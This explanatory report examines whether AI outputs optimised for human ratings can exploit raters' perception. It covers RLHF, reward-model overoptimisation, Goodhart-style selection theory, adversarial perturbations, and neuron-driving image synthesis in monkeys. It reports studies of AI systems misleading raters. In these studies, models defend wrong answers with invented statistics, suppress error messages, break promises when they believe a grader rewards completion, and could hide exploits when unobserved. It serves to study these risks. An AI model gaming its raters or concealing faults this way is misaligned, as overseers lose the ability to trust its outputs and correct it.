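# Optimised stimuli that exploit the perception of human overseers and raters

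## What raters judge and how an output could exploit their perception

A perceptual exploit is an output of an AI system that gets a higher rating because of how people perceive it, without being better. Many AI systems learn partly from the judgements of raters, who compare or score outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model. Overseers, who decide whether a system's output or action is acceptable, rely on the same senses. If some images, voices or texts win approval for reasons unrelated to their quality, a process that optimises for approval might produce more of them. Neuroscience, psychology and machine learning all provide evidence on whether this happens.

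On Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, a visitor types a description of a picture, receives images from two unnamed generators and clicks on the better one. Crowdsourced raters like these are often untrained and may spend only about a minute on a comparison, according to Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million Arena votes, on images from more than 100 generators, to train generators further. Paid raters follow a longer routine. According to Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, contractors for OpenAI read a real user's message to ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies.

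### From a choice to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces several outputs for the same request, and raters compare them. Developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters would choose. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The reward model is used in place of raters at this stage because asking people about every output would cost too much.

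*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual form of the reward model, which rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The network assigns each image $x$, given the request $c$, a single number $r(x,c)$. The probability that a rater prefers image A to image B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A,c) - r(B,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

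Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training changes the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a vote for a picture's accuracy raises its score in the same way as a vote for its pleasant colours.

The last step is to train the generator using the score. In each round of training on the image generator FLUX.2, Ban and colleagues had it produce 24 images for each of 48 requests. They scored the images and shifted the generator towards those that scored higher than the other 23 for the same request. Over 150 rounds, about 173,000 images were scored without a person looking at any of them. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score, and too much of it is harmful. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that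 excessive training can end in nonsense with a high score, because a reward model scores every possible string of words, including the vast majority that mean nothing to a reader. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty that keeps the model's outputs statistically close to those it produced before training.

### Three quantities that can come apart

True quality is how good an output is by the standard the rating is meant to measure. The human rating is a person's judgement of the output under the conditions of the job, and the reward model's score predicts that rating. Wen and colleagues separated the three in a reading comprehension experiment. Groups of three to five people had established which answers were correct, with no time limit. Individual raters then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and a reward model predicted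 human judgements.

For a second task, programming, the researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they used passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in. This correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts. Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A model trained on the stand-in was therefore learning something closer to human approval than to correctness.

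An output can exploit the reward model without fooling people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites AI judges that rewarded responses made up only of punctuation, which a human rater would reject at a glance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search method that finds poor responses to which leading reward models give high scores. Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect that fooling people is harder. During training, the model receives the reward model's score but never the human rating, so a trick learned from the reward model must also happen to work on people. A trick that does is harder to catch, because it may also fool the developers who check a few outputs by eye.

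It can be difficult to tell which gap an output has exploited. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best version won only 51% of comparisons with the original generator according to one AI judge, and 42% according to another. Its images drifted towards generic embellishment and sometimes left out things the user had asked for. The reward model may have predicted people's votes wrongly, or it may have predicted them correctly because people in a hurry do click on the more ornate picture. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because these win rates came from AI judges and the live public votes were on other versions, trained with extra checks.

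### Why a rater may approve a bad output

Exploited perception is one of four reasons a rater may wrongly approve an output. In this case, the rater can see or hear the relevant material but is misled by how it looks or sounds. In images, brightness, contrast and saturation could plausibly have this effect. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise its score through such features while ignoring the request. The warning concerns reward models, and whether human raters share the weakness needs separate evidence. To reduce this risk in their own reward model, Ban and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images by up to 5%.

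Sometimes the rater lacks the information that would reveal the fault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees a clean log does not know whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. If the rater assumes the best about clean logs, the rater will score a run with a suppressed error above one with a visible error, and training will teach the assistant to suppress errors. Perceiving the log perfectly would not help, because the log does not contain the missing information.

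An argument can also mislead a rater who perceives it correctly. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, a trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. One rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The rater reasoned from a false premise, which checking the passage would have exposed.

Finally, the rater may want something other than the stated goal. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked on several companies' models says they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output. Less extreme cases are probably more common. A rater may want to finish quickly, or may choose the prettier picture when the developer wanted to know which one followed the request. Deadlines also encourage raters to rush. A Guardian report quoted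 in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's models whose time to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google replied that such ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

These reasons overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp an object because it hovered between the object and the camera. This case combines a missing viewpoint with a misjudgement of depth. Time pressure makes available information effectively missing when nobody has time to read it. A confident tone or a tidy layout works partly as perception and partly as argument. The standard can also be unclear. Preferring a more colourful picture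 is an error if the rating is meant to record faithfulness to the request, but if it is meant to record which picture people like, the one they prefer is better and no exploit has taken place.

Identifying what would correct a rater's verdict can help distinguish the four reasons. Supplying the missing fact corrects the verdict in the software case, and checking the source corrects it for the invented statistics. If an output exploits perception, a change in presentation should correct the verdict, such as another viewpoint, a longer look, or the same words in plain type. Many experiments on raters do not include that comparison, so their results fit more than one of the four reasons.

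### Perturbations, budgets and transfer

The clearest demonstrations that optimisation can exploit a perceptual system come from artificial systems. A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in vision research, has 150,528 of them. An adversarial perturbation is a change to these numbers, computed to push a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) towards a wrong answer. The attacker uses the network's weights to calculate whether a small increase or a small decrease in each number would favour the wrong category. The attacker then moves every number a little in the favourable direction and repeats the process, keeping the whole change within a limit called the perturbation budget.

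Tiny changes can add up. If each number affects the wrong category's score by 0.001 per unit, then shifting all 150,528 numbers by 2 units, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 301. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 1. Real networks are not this simple, but for small changes the approximation is often good enough for the attack to work.

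Researchers commonly measure the size of a change $\delta$ in one of two ways. The first takes the largest change to any single number, and the second adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Turning one black pixel white gives a largest change of 255 and a total of about 442. Shifting every number in the picture by 2 gives a largest change of 2 but a total of about 776. Neither measure shows whether a person would notice the change. A faint ripple that disappears in a photograph of grass may stand out against a clear sky, though both measures give it the same size. A claim that a perturbation is "small" should therefore come with the measure and budget used and, if the claim concerns people, a test of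 whether they can see the perturbation.

A stimulus transfers when it is designed on one system and also works on another. Experiments on people depend on transfer, because nobody can read off from a brain how each pixel should change. Experimenters instead compute the stimulus on a network, the guide model, and then show it to a person. The stimulus may not transfer, since networks can use signals that people cannot see. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from 2017 in which a network called CycleGAN had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It learned to store the photograph's details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. From a patch of map that looked solid grey, it restored the black dots on a white roof. A rater cannot respond to a pattern they cannot see, even if it can mislead a network.

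Human feedback training has the same structure as these experiments. Developers fit a network to human choices, optimise outputs against it, and hope that people like the results. The reward model acts as the guide model, so an exploit found against it works on raters only if it transfers to them. Because the reward model is trained directly on human judgements, it may be a better guide to human weaknesses than a network trained only to name objects.

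### What would have to be true

A perceptual exploit matters in practice only if three conditions hold. First, some change in how an output looks, sounds or reads must raise people's ratings of it without improving the output. Because a reward model pools the votes of many people, individual quirks largely cancel out, so the effect must also be one that many people share.

The optimiser must also be able to find the stimulus. A laboratory procedure can adjust each pixel separately, whereas training adjusts a generator's weights, which changes all its images at once. Training also penalises the generator for moving away from its starting point, which rules out much of what it could otherwise reach. Even if the stimulus is within reach, the optimiser may first find a real improvement, or a flaw in the reward model that has no effect on people.

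Finally, the exploit must work under real rating conditions. An effect that appears when an image is shown for a fraction of a second may vanish when a rater studies two images side by side for a minute, and an effect on forced guesses may not change a judgment when the rater has better grounds for it. The effect need not be large, though. If a feature shifts choices from 50% to 52%, no single rater will notice, but 10,000 votes are enough to distinguish the shift from chance. Most of the available experiments test only one of these conditions, and a strong result on one cannot make up for missing evidence on another.

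An exploit could arise by two routes. One is blind selection, in which training strengthens whatever scored well, and the model doesn't need to represent a rater. For example, if an image generator happens to produce slightly glossier images and raters score them slightly higher, training makes its images glossier still. The mathematics of selection determines how far this drift can go.

In deliberate search, an agent has some picture of whoever will judge its output and looks for what will win their approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a disposition of this kind, though towards automated graders. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the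 task, and others on documents stating that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so training had made the model's conduct depend far more on what it believed about its grader. The experiment did not test whether a model can work out what sways human sight or hearing, which it would also need to do to exploit raters' perception by deliberate search.

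Blind selection can exploit only weaknesses that affected scores during training, and it should affect outputs in the same way whoever is looking. An agent that searches deliberately could use anything it has learned about human vision, tailor the output to a particular overseer, and leave out the exploit when it expects no one to check. Changing the reward model might remove a blindly selected exploit, but a deliberate agent could study the new model to exploit it too.

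## Theory: what selection on human ratings favours

When developers select outputs by human rating, the outputs usually get better and also exploit raters' perception more. A simple model shows how much of the gain in ratings comes from each, and when quality stops rising.

### A rating as quality plus a bonus

Suppose every output has a true quality $Q$ and a perceptual bonus $B$, the part of its rating that comes from how people perceive it. The rating is $R = Q + B$, so an output with a negative bonus looks worse than it is. Assume for now that quality and bonus are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other. Both follow normal distributions with an average of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the bonus.

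A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. Ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$. The highest of 100 normal draws lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rating is 2.80. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of a high rating is quality:

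$$E[Q \mid R = r] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2}\, r = 0.8\,r$$

The winner therefore has an expected quality of about 2.24 and an expected bonus of about 0.56. If the developer picks from 10,000 outputs instead, quality and exploitation both rise, to about 3.45 and 0.86. Choosing by true quality would have given 3.85, so the developer loses about a tenth of the possible gain because of the bonus.

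Only differences between outputs matter in this model. If all of a generator's images are equally glossy, gloss can't decide which of them wins.

### Rare, very large bonuses

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the effects of optimising a flawed measure, points out that of normal draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. A very high rating therefore most likely combines substantial quality with some bonus, because an extreme amount of either would be less probable.

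In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that a bonus exceeds $b$ is $0.01/b^2$, for any $b$ above 0.1. Most bonuses are tiny, but 1 output in 100 gains more than 1 point, 1 in 10,000 more than 10 points and 1 in a million more than 100. The table compares this case with the normal one, and with a simpler case in which 1 output in 1,000 contains a trick worth 10 points and the others have no bonus.

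| Distribution of the bonus | Quality, best-rated of 100 | Of 10,000 | Of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.24 | 3.45 | 4.35 |
| Rare trick worth 10 points | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the best-rated of a million outputs is almost always the one with the largest bonus, and its quality is hardly above average. The rare trick lowers the winner's quality at intermediate sample sizes. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten outputs with the trick, so the winner is only the best of those ten. A sample of a million contains about a thousand of them, so the winner's quality recovers.

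*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of the two extreme rows. If the bonus is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs rated above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the tail of the bonus is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

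Human ratings probably do not have truly heavy tails, because rating scales have a maximum and a picture can win only one vote in a comparison, however captivating it is. The more realistic danger is a rare trick that raises ratings, and the increase only has to be large compared with the ordinary spread of quality.

Independence is the weaker assumption. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a proposal full of extremely clever manipulation would break the usual link between an expert's opinion and the proposal's merit, and that independent noise is a poor model of such a break. Quality and appearance may also compete, for example if ornament crowds out something the user asked for. With normal distributions and a correlation $\rho$ between quality and bonus, the rule becomes:

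$$E[Q \mid R = r] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}\; r$$

Selection lowers quality only if the numerator is negative. This requires quality and the bonus to be negatively correlated, and the bonus to vary more than quality. With the original standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the bonus, no correlation is strong enough to make the numerator negative.

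### The reward model adds errors of its own

Training usually optimises the reward model's score, which is $Q + B + E$, where $E$ is the reward model's error in predicting the rating. If the error is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has, on average, a quality of about 1.67, a bonus of 0.42 and an error of 1.67.

The error part exploits only the network's mistakes, so people have no particular reason to like the result. It also takes up part of the selection, which is why the bonus in this example is smaller than the 0.56 that selection by human ratings produced. A reward model's errors therefore give raters some accidental protection, which shrinks as the model reproduces their quirks more accurately.

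Gao and colleagues measured an effect of the error term called overoptimisation, in which a reward model's score rises while quality falls. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first, but later fell while the small model's score kept climbing.

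The researchers measured how far each trained model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ give to each output $y$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero for identical models, and its unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 nats for 100 outputs and 8.2 for 10,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the large model's score under best-of-n sampling followed the curve

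$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because in the rule above quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as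 length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem.

More comparisons postpone the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the expected gain in a model with normally distributed quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Raising the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which increases the limit by about 40%. The researchers tested the predicted growth on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best achievable score rose as predicted, and still did so when they added random noise that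 reversed 33.6% of the labels.

Random mistakes by raters therefore do limited harm. But when many raters share a liking for glossy images, more comparisons teach the reward model to predict that liking more precisely. None of these experiments measured that effect, because they treated a network's output as the truth. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between people's labels and what they actually want as a separate source of overoptimisation that their experiment does not capture.

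### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

With the penalty for drift that developers commonly add, the model maximises its expected score minus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where a larger $\lambda$ holds it closer to the start. In principle, the best solution gives an output with score $u(y)$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{u(y)/\lambda}$$

An exploit that the starting model almost never produces must score very high to become common. This requirement limits such exploits well when errors in the score are light-tailed.

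The penalty on divergence can fail when rating errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues proved. In the heavy-tailed example above, a bonus of more than 1,000 points occurs once in 100 million outputs. A model that produced such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would raise its average rating by at least 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.13 nats. A model that produced bonuses above a million points once in 100,000 outputs would also gain at least 10 points, at a divergence of 0.0002 nats. The penalty almost disappears while the average rating stays high, and nearly all outputs are no better than the originals.

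Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only sequences that the chat model would almost never write. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the error term is not heavy-tailed, but they leave open how human ratings behave at the extremes.

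In practice, the penalty may do little more than end training early. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the large model's score depended only on how far the language model had drifted. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

### Why errors can lie so close to ordinary images

A perceptual exploit can be less visible than gloss and might consist of slight changes across a whole image. There is a geometric reason to expect classifiers to have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connected adversarial perturbations with the ordinary mistakes that networks make on noisy images.

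Take an image that a classifier labels correctly and add random normal noise with a standard deviation of $s$ to each of its numbers. Suppose 1% of the noisy copies get the wrong label, and suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal quantity with standard deviation $s$, and it exceeds $2.33s$ in 1% of cases, so the boundary must lie $2.33s$ away. In general, for an error rate $\mu$ below one half,

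$$\text{distance} = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

In an image of 150,528 numbers, random noise typically has a length of $s\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388s$. Nearly all of it points in directions that do not affect the label. A change aimed at the boundary can therefore be about 167 times shorter than random noise that causes an error once in a hundred tries. If that change is spread evenly, it alters each number by only $0.006s$.

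Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found errors at about the distances the formula predicts. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, with each number in the image scaled from 0 to 1, and a search found one at 0.189. Training on noisy images or adversarial perturbations tended to move the errors further away.

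The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is more general and holds for boundaries of any shape. If noisy copies of an image fall into the set of errors with probability $\mu$, then at least half of them lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bounds the distance only for the noisy copies, and the clean original could lie further from an error if the boundary curves around it.

Applying this theorem to people is an inference. It assumes a fixed set of images that the viewer gets wrong, but a person may judge the same image differently on a second look. People also cope better with noise than the networks of 2019 did, and a lower error rate at a given noise level means the nearest error can be farther away. Even if there is an error nearby, someone has to find the direction to it, usually with a guide model when the viewer is a person. The theorem makes it plausible that people are susceptible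 to small changes. Experiments have found some susceptibility, and experiments are also needed to establish its size. The theorem also applies to a reward model that classifies images as acceptable or unacceptable, though the model's errors nearest to an image may not transfer to people.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The bonus can also come from what the rater doesn't see. Lang and colleagues, whose example of the suppressed error message appeared earlier, proved a general result about such cases. They assume a rater who sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and scores the system by that belief. Averaged over a system's behaviour, the score $J_{\text{obs}}$ is

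$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $J$ is the true quality, $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates it and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

If the system with the highest possible rating has lower true quality than the best system, raters must overestimate it more than they do the best system, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and hiding errors is one example. They use *overjustification* for reducing underestimation at the expense of true quality. For instance, an assistant might fill a log with needless detail to prove that an installation worked. This makes the rater's impression more accurate but gives the user a worse result.

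The arithmetic does not depend on why the rater is wrong, so it extends the result beyond the case Lang and colleagues studied to raters who see everything and misjudge it. It also broadens the idea of a bonus, because a good output that looks bad creates pressure to improve its appearance, and some of that effort may detract from its substance.

Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for the problem if they knew exactly what raters saw and what raters believed about the parts they didn't see. In some cases, developers could then infer what the raters value from their choices, up to a constant that makes no difference. In other cases, several different accounts of the raters' values fit the choices equally well, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't show which is correct.

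### Varied training and reward-seeking

Selection acts on habits as well as on single outputs. A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or learn to predict what its grader will reward and then do that. Work on reinforcement learning suggests when the second, more general habit might spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical description of the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during this training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. As the number of tasks grows, the model gets less practice at a trick that suits only one of them, but it still practises a general strategy on all of them.

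*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, analyses a simplified case. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't. Both approaches improve with use, and the improvements partly transfer to similar tasks. If reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average, and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, it eventually dominates once the tasks are varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about it. One reader replied that thinking about reward has a downside, and that training should not favour it if it only relies on skills the model needs anyway.

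The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that training made OpenAI's o3 depend more on what it believed about its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

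### Whether training reaches improvement or exploits first

If real improvements are easier to find than exploits, training will find them first, and developers can stop before exploits become common. The formula for the drift penalty shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10% of a starting model's outputs contain a real improvement worth 1 point and one in a million contains an exploit worth 2 points, while the rest score 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the model that maximises the penalised score produces the improvement 94% of the time and the exploit about 0.1% of the time. The exploit stays rare, despite scoring twice as much, because the starting model almost never produces it. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.08$, the exploit makes up 73% of outputs.

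Actual training can favour common behaviour even more strongly, because a model can only learn from outputs it produces. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model's existing behaviour shapes what training strengthens. The curves Gao and colleagues measured are also consistent with this, since the large model's score rose before it fell.

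The head start may not last, however. As training spreads the easy improvements to nearly all outputs, the outputs differ less in quality, so selection raises quality less. Suppose the standard deviation of quality has shrunk to 0.25 while that of the bonus is still 0.5. The best-rated of 100 outputs is then only 0.28 points better than average and has a bonus of 1.12, so four-fifths of the gain in rating is exploitation. Further selection then reduces quality if the correlation between quality and bonus is below −0.5. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model's own errors, but new raters with the same perceptual bias will favour the same exploit.

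The argument also assumes that exploits are rare, but some are more common than others. Image generators already vary colour and contrast, and language models already vary the length and confidence of their answers, so if raters overvalue those features, training can act on them from the first round. A precise pattern of tiny pixel changes is much less likely to arise by chance, and scores for whole images provide little guidance towards it. Selection on ratings alone is therefore more likely to exaggerate ordinary features than to produce the hidden perturbations that researchers compute for neural networks. Experiments, including a disputed one by Wen and colleagues, have examined whether training on human approval has already taught models to mislead raters.

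## Neural recordings: images synthesised to drive visual neurons

Neuroscientists can test directly whether computed images push a visual system's responses outside their usual range by recording from neurons in a monkey's brain while the animal looks at a screen. In primates, signals from the eyes pass through a chain of visual areas. The first, V1, responds mainly to edges and fine patterns. V4, in the middle, responds to curves, textures and colour, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end, responds to complex shapes and objects. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so researchers usually measure responses in spikes per second.

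### Computing an image from a fitted network

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in V4 above naturally occurring levels. A site is the tissue next to one electrode, which often picks up several neurons at once.

The researchers first showed monkeys natural images and recorded each site's response. They gave the same images to a neural network trained to recognise objects, and matched each site to the network's units that responded similarly. They used this fitted network as the guide model to compute new images that would raise a site's predicted response. They then showed these images to the monkeys and measured the real responses.

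The sites responded about 40% more strongly to these images than to natural ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. Strong activity alone could come from a crude feature, such as high contrast, that excites the whole area, so the researchers also tried the harder task of driving one site as strongly as possible while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the sites they tested, the target's activity rose with little increase in its neighbours. This worked even for sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual scene, though Bashivan and colleagues describe their control as "not yet perfect".

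The guide model predicted responses to the synthetic images with about 54% accuracy, against nearly 90% for natural images. Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimisation to the same loss of accuracy in reward models. In V4, the measured activity still ended well above the levels seen with natural images, so a guide model's errors can shrink an effect without removing it. Retraining the model on responses to the synthetic images might have reduced the errors, but the researchers had not yet done this. Raters would notice the images in a rating task, because they don't resemble natural objects.

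### Search guided by the neuron's own firing

An experimenter who can keep measuring a neuron's responses doesn't need a model of the neuron to guide the search. In closed-loop synthesis, researchers make some images, measure the response and use the measurements to make the next images. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluated one such method. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search starts with 20 random codes, and each picture's score is the neuron's response to it. A genetic algorithm, which needs no information about how the neuron works, then produces 20 new codes by mixing the higher-scoring ones and adding small random changes.

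Earlier experiments had used XDream to find strong stimuli for neurons in V1 and IT. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on units in artificial networks so that they could compare its images with more than 1.4 million photographs. For a unit that had learned to detect goldfish, the highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 in the whole collection. XDream reached 72.42 after showing the unit 10,000 synthetic images. In 26 of the 28 network layers tested, its images typically drove units more strongly than any photograph in the collection. Searches from different random starts reached similar activations with different images, so a unit can have many such stimuli.

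A search can find only images that its generator can produce. Wang and Ponce (2026) compared two generators on the same neurons in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. DeePSim produces textures that seldom contain a whole object, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. In each session with one of two macaques, the researchers chose a site in V1, V4 or posterior IT and ran a search with each generator, mixing the two sets of images so that conditions were equal. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The researchers kept 154 of 170 paired searches and counted a search as successful if the site's firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

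| Area | Successful searches, texture generator | Successful searches, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

More than a third of the searches in IT failed to meet this standard, which is lower than beating the best natural images. Searches with the object generator never succeeded at the V1 sites that responded to optimised textures, which shows how much a generator can restrict a search.

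In IT, the two generators produced very different pictures that evoked similar firing rates. For one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, while the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass whose neck had a similar curved edge. Wang and Ponce conclude that many IT sites respond to local features like this edge, which can appear in both realistic and abstract pictures. A stimulus can therefore drive these neurons strongly without looking strange.

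The researchers also varied the final images of the object searches in many directions. After successful searches, firing tended to peak close to the final image and fall away on both sides, which suggests that the search had reached at least a local maximum. Units in artificial networks responded more strongly to the optimised textures at every layer, even the last, whereas Wang and Ponce had found no such preference in posterior IT. An image computed on a network may therefore contain more texture than is best for driving the brain, which is one reason it might transfer poorly.

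### Small changes to natural photographs

Raters would find it harder to notice an exploit that left a photograph looking almost unchanged. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested whether such subtle changes to an image can control activity in IT. They ran six experiments in three macaques, each over two days.

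On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each while electrodes recorded from IT. The researchers selected recording sites that responded reliably, typically about ten. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network, one trained on adversarially perturbed images to make it less sensitive to small changes, to these sites' responses. They then used it to compute changes to a new set of photographs. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order, typically 40 times each. In most experiments, each image appeared for a tenth of a second at a time.

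The aim was to raise activity in a chosen pattern across the sites and otherwise leave it alone. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in activity at $n$ sites when an altered photograph replaces the original, and let $u$ be the target pattern, scaled to a length of 1. The shift along the target is $\Delta \cdot u$. In effect, the computer made this shift as large as it could while keeping the side effects within a budget $b$:

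$$\frac{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}} \le b$$

If the target is a single site, the left side is the typical size of the change at the other sites. For example, if the target site rises by 3 units and each of nine others rises by 0.5, the shift along the target is 3 and the side effect is 0.5. One unit is the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural photographs, so a site's natural range covers about 4 units. The researchers also corrected for the tendency of some sites to fire together, and they set $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

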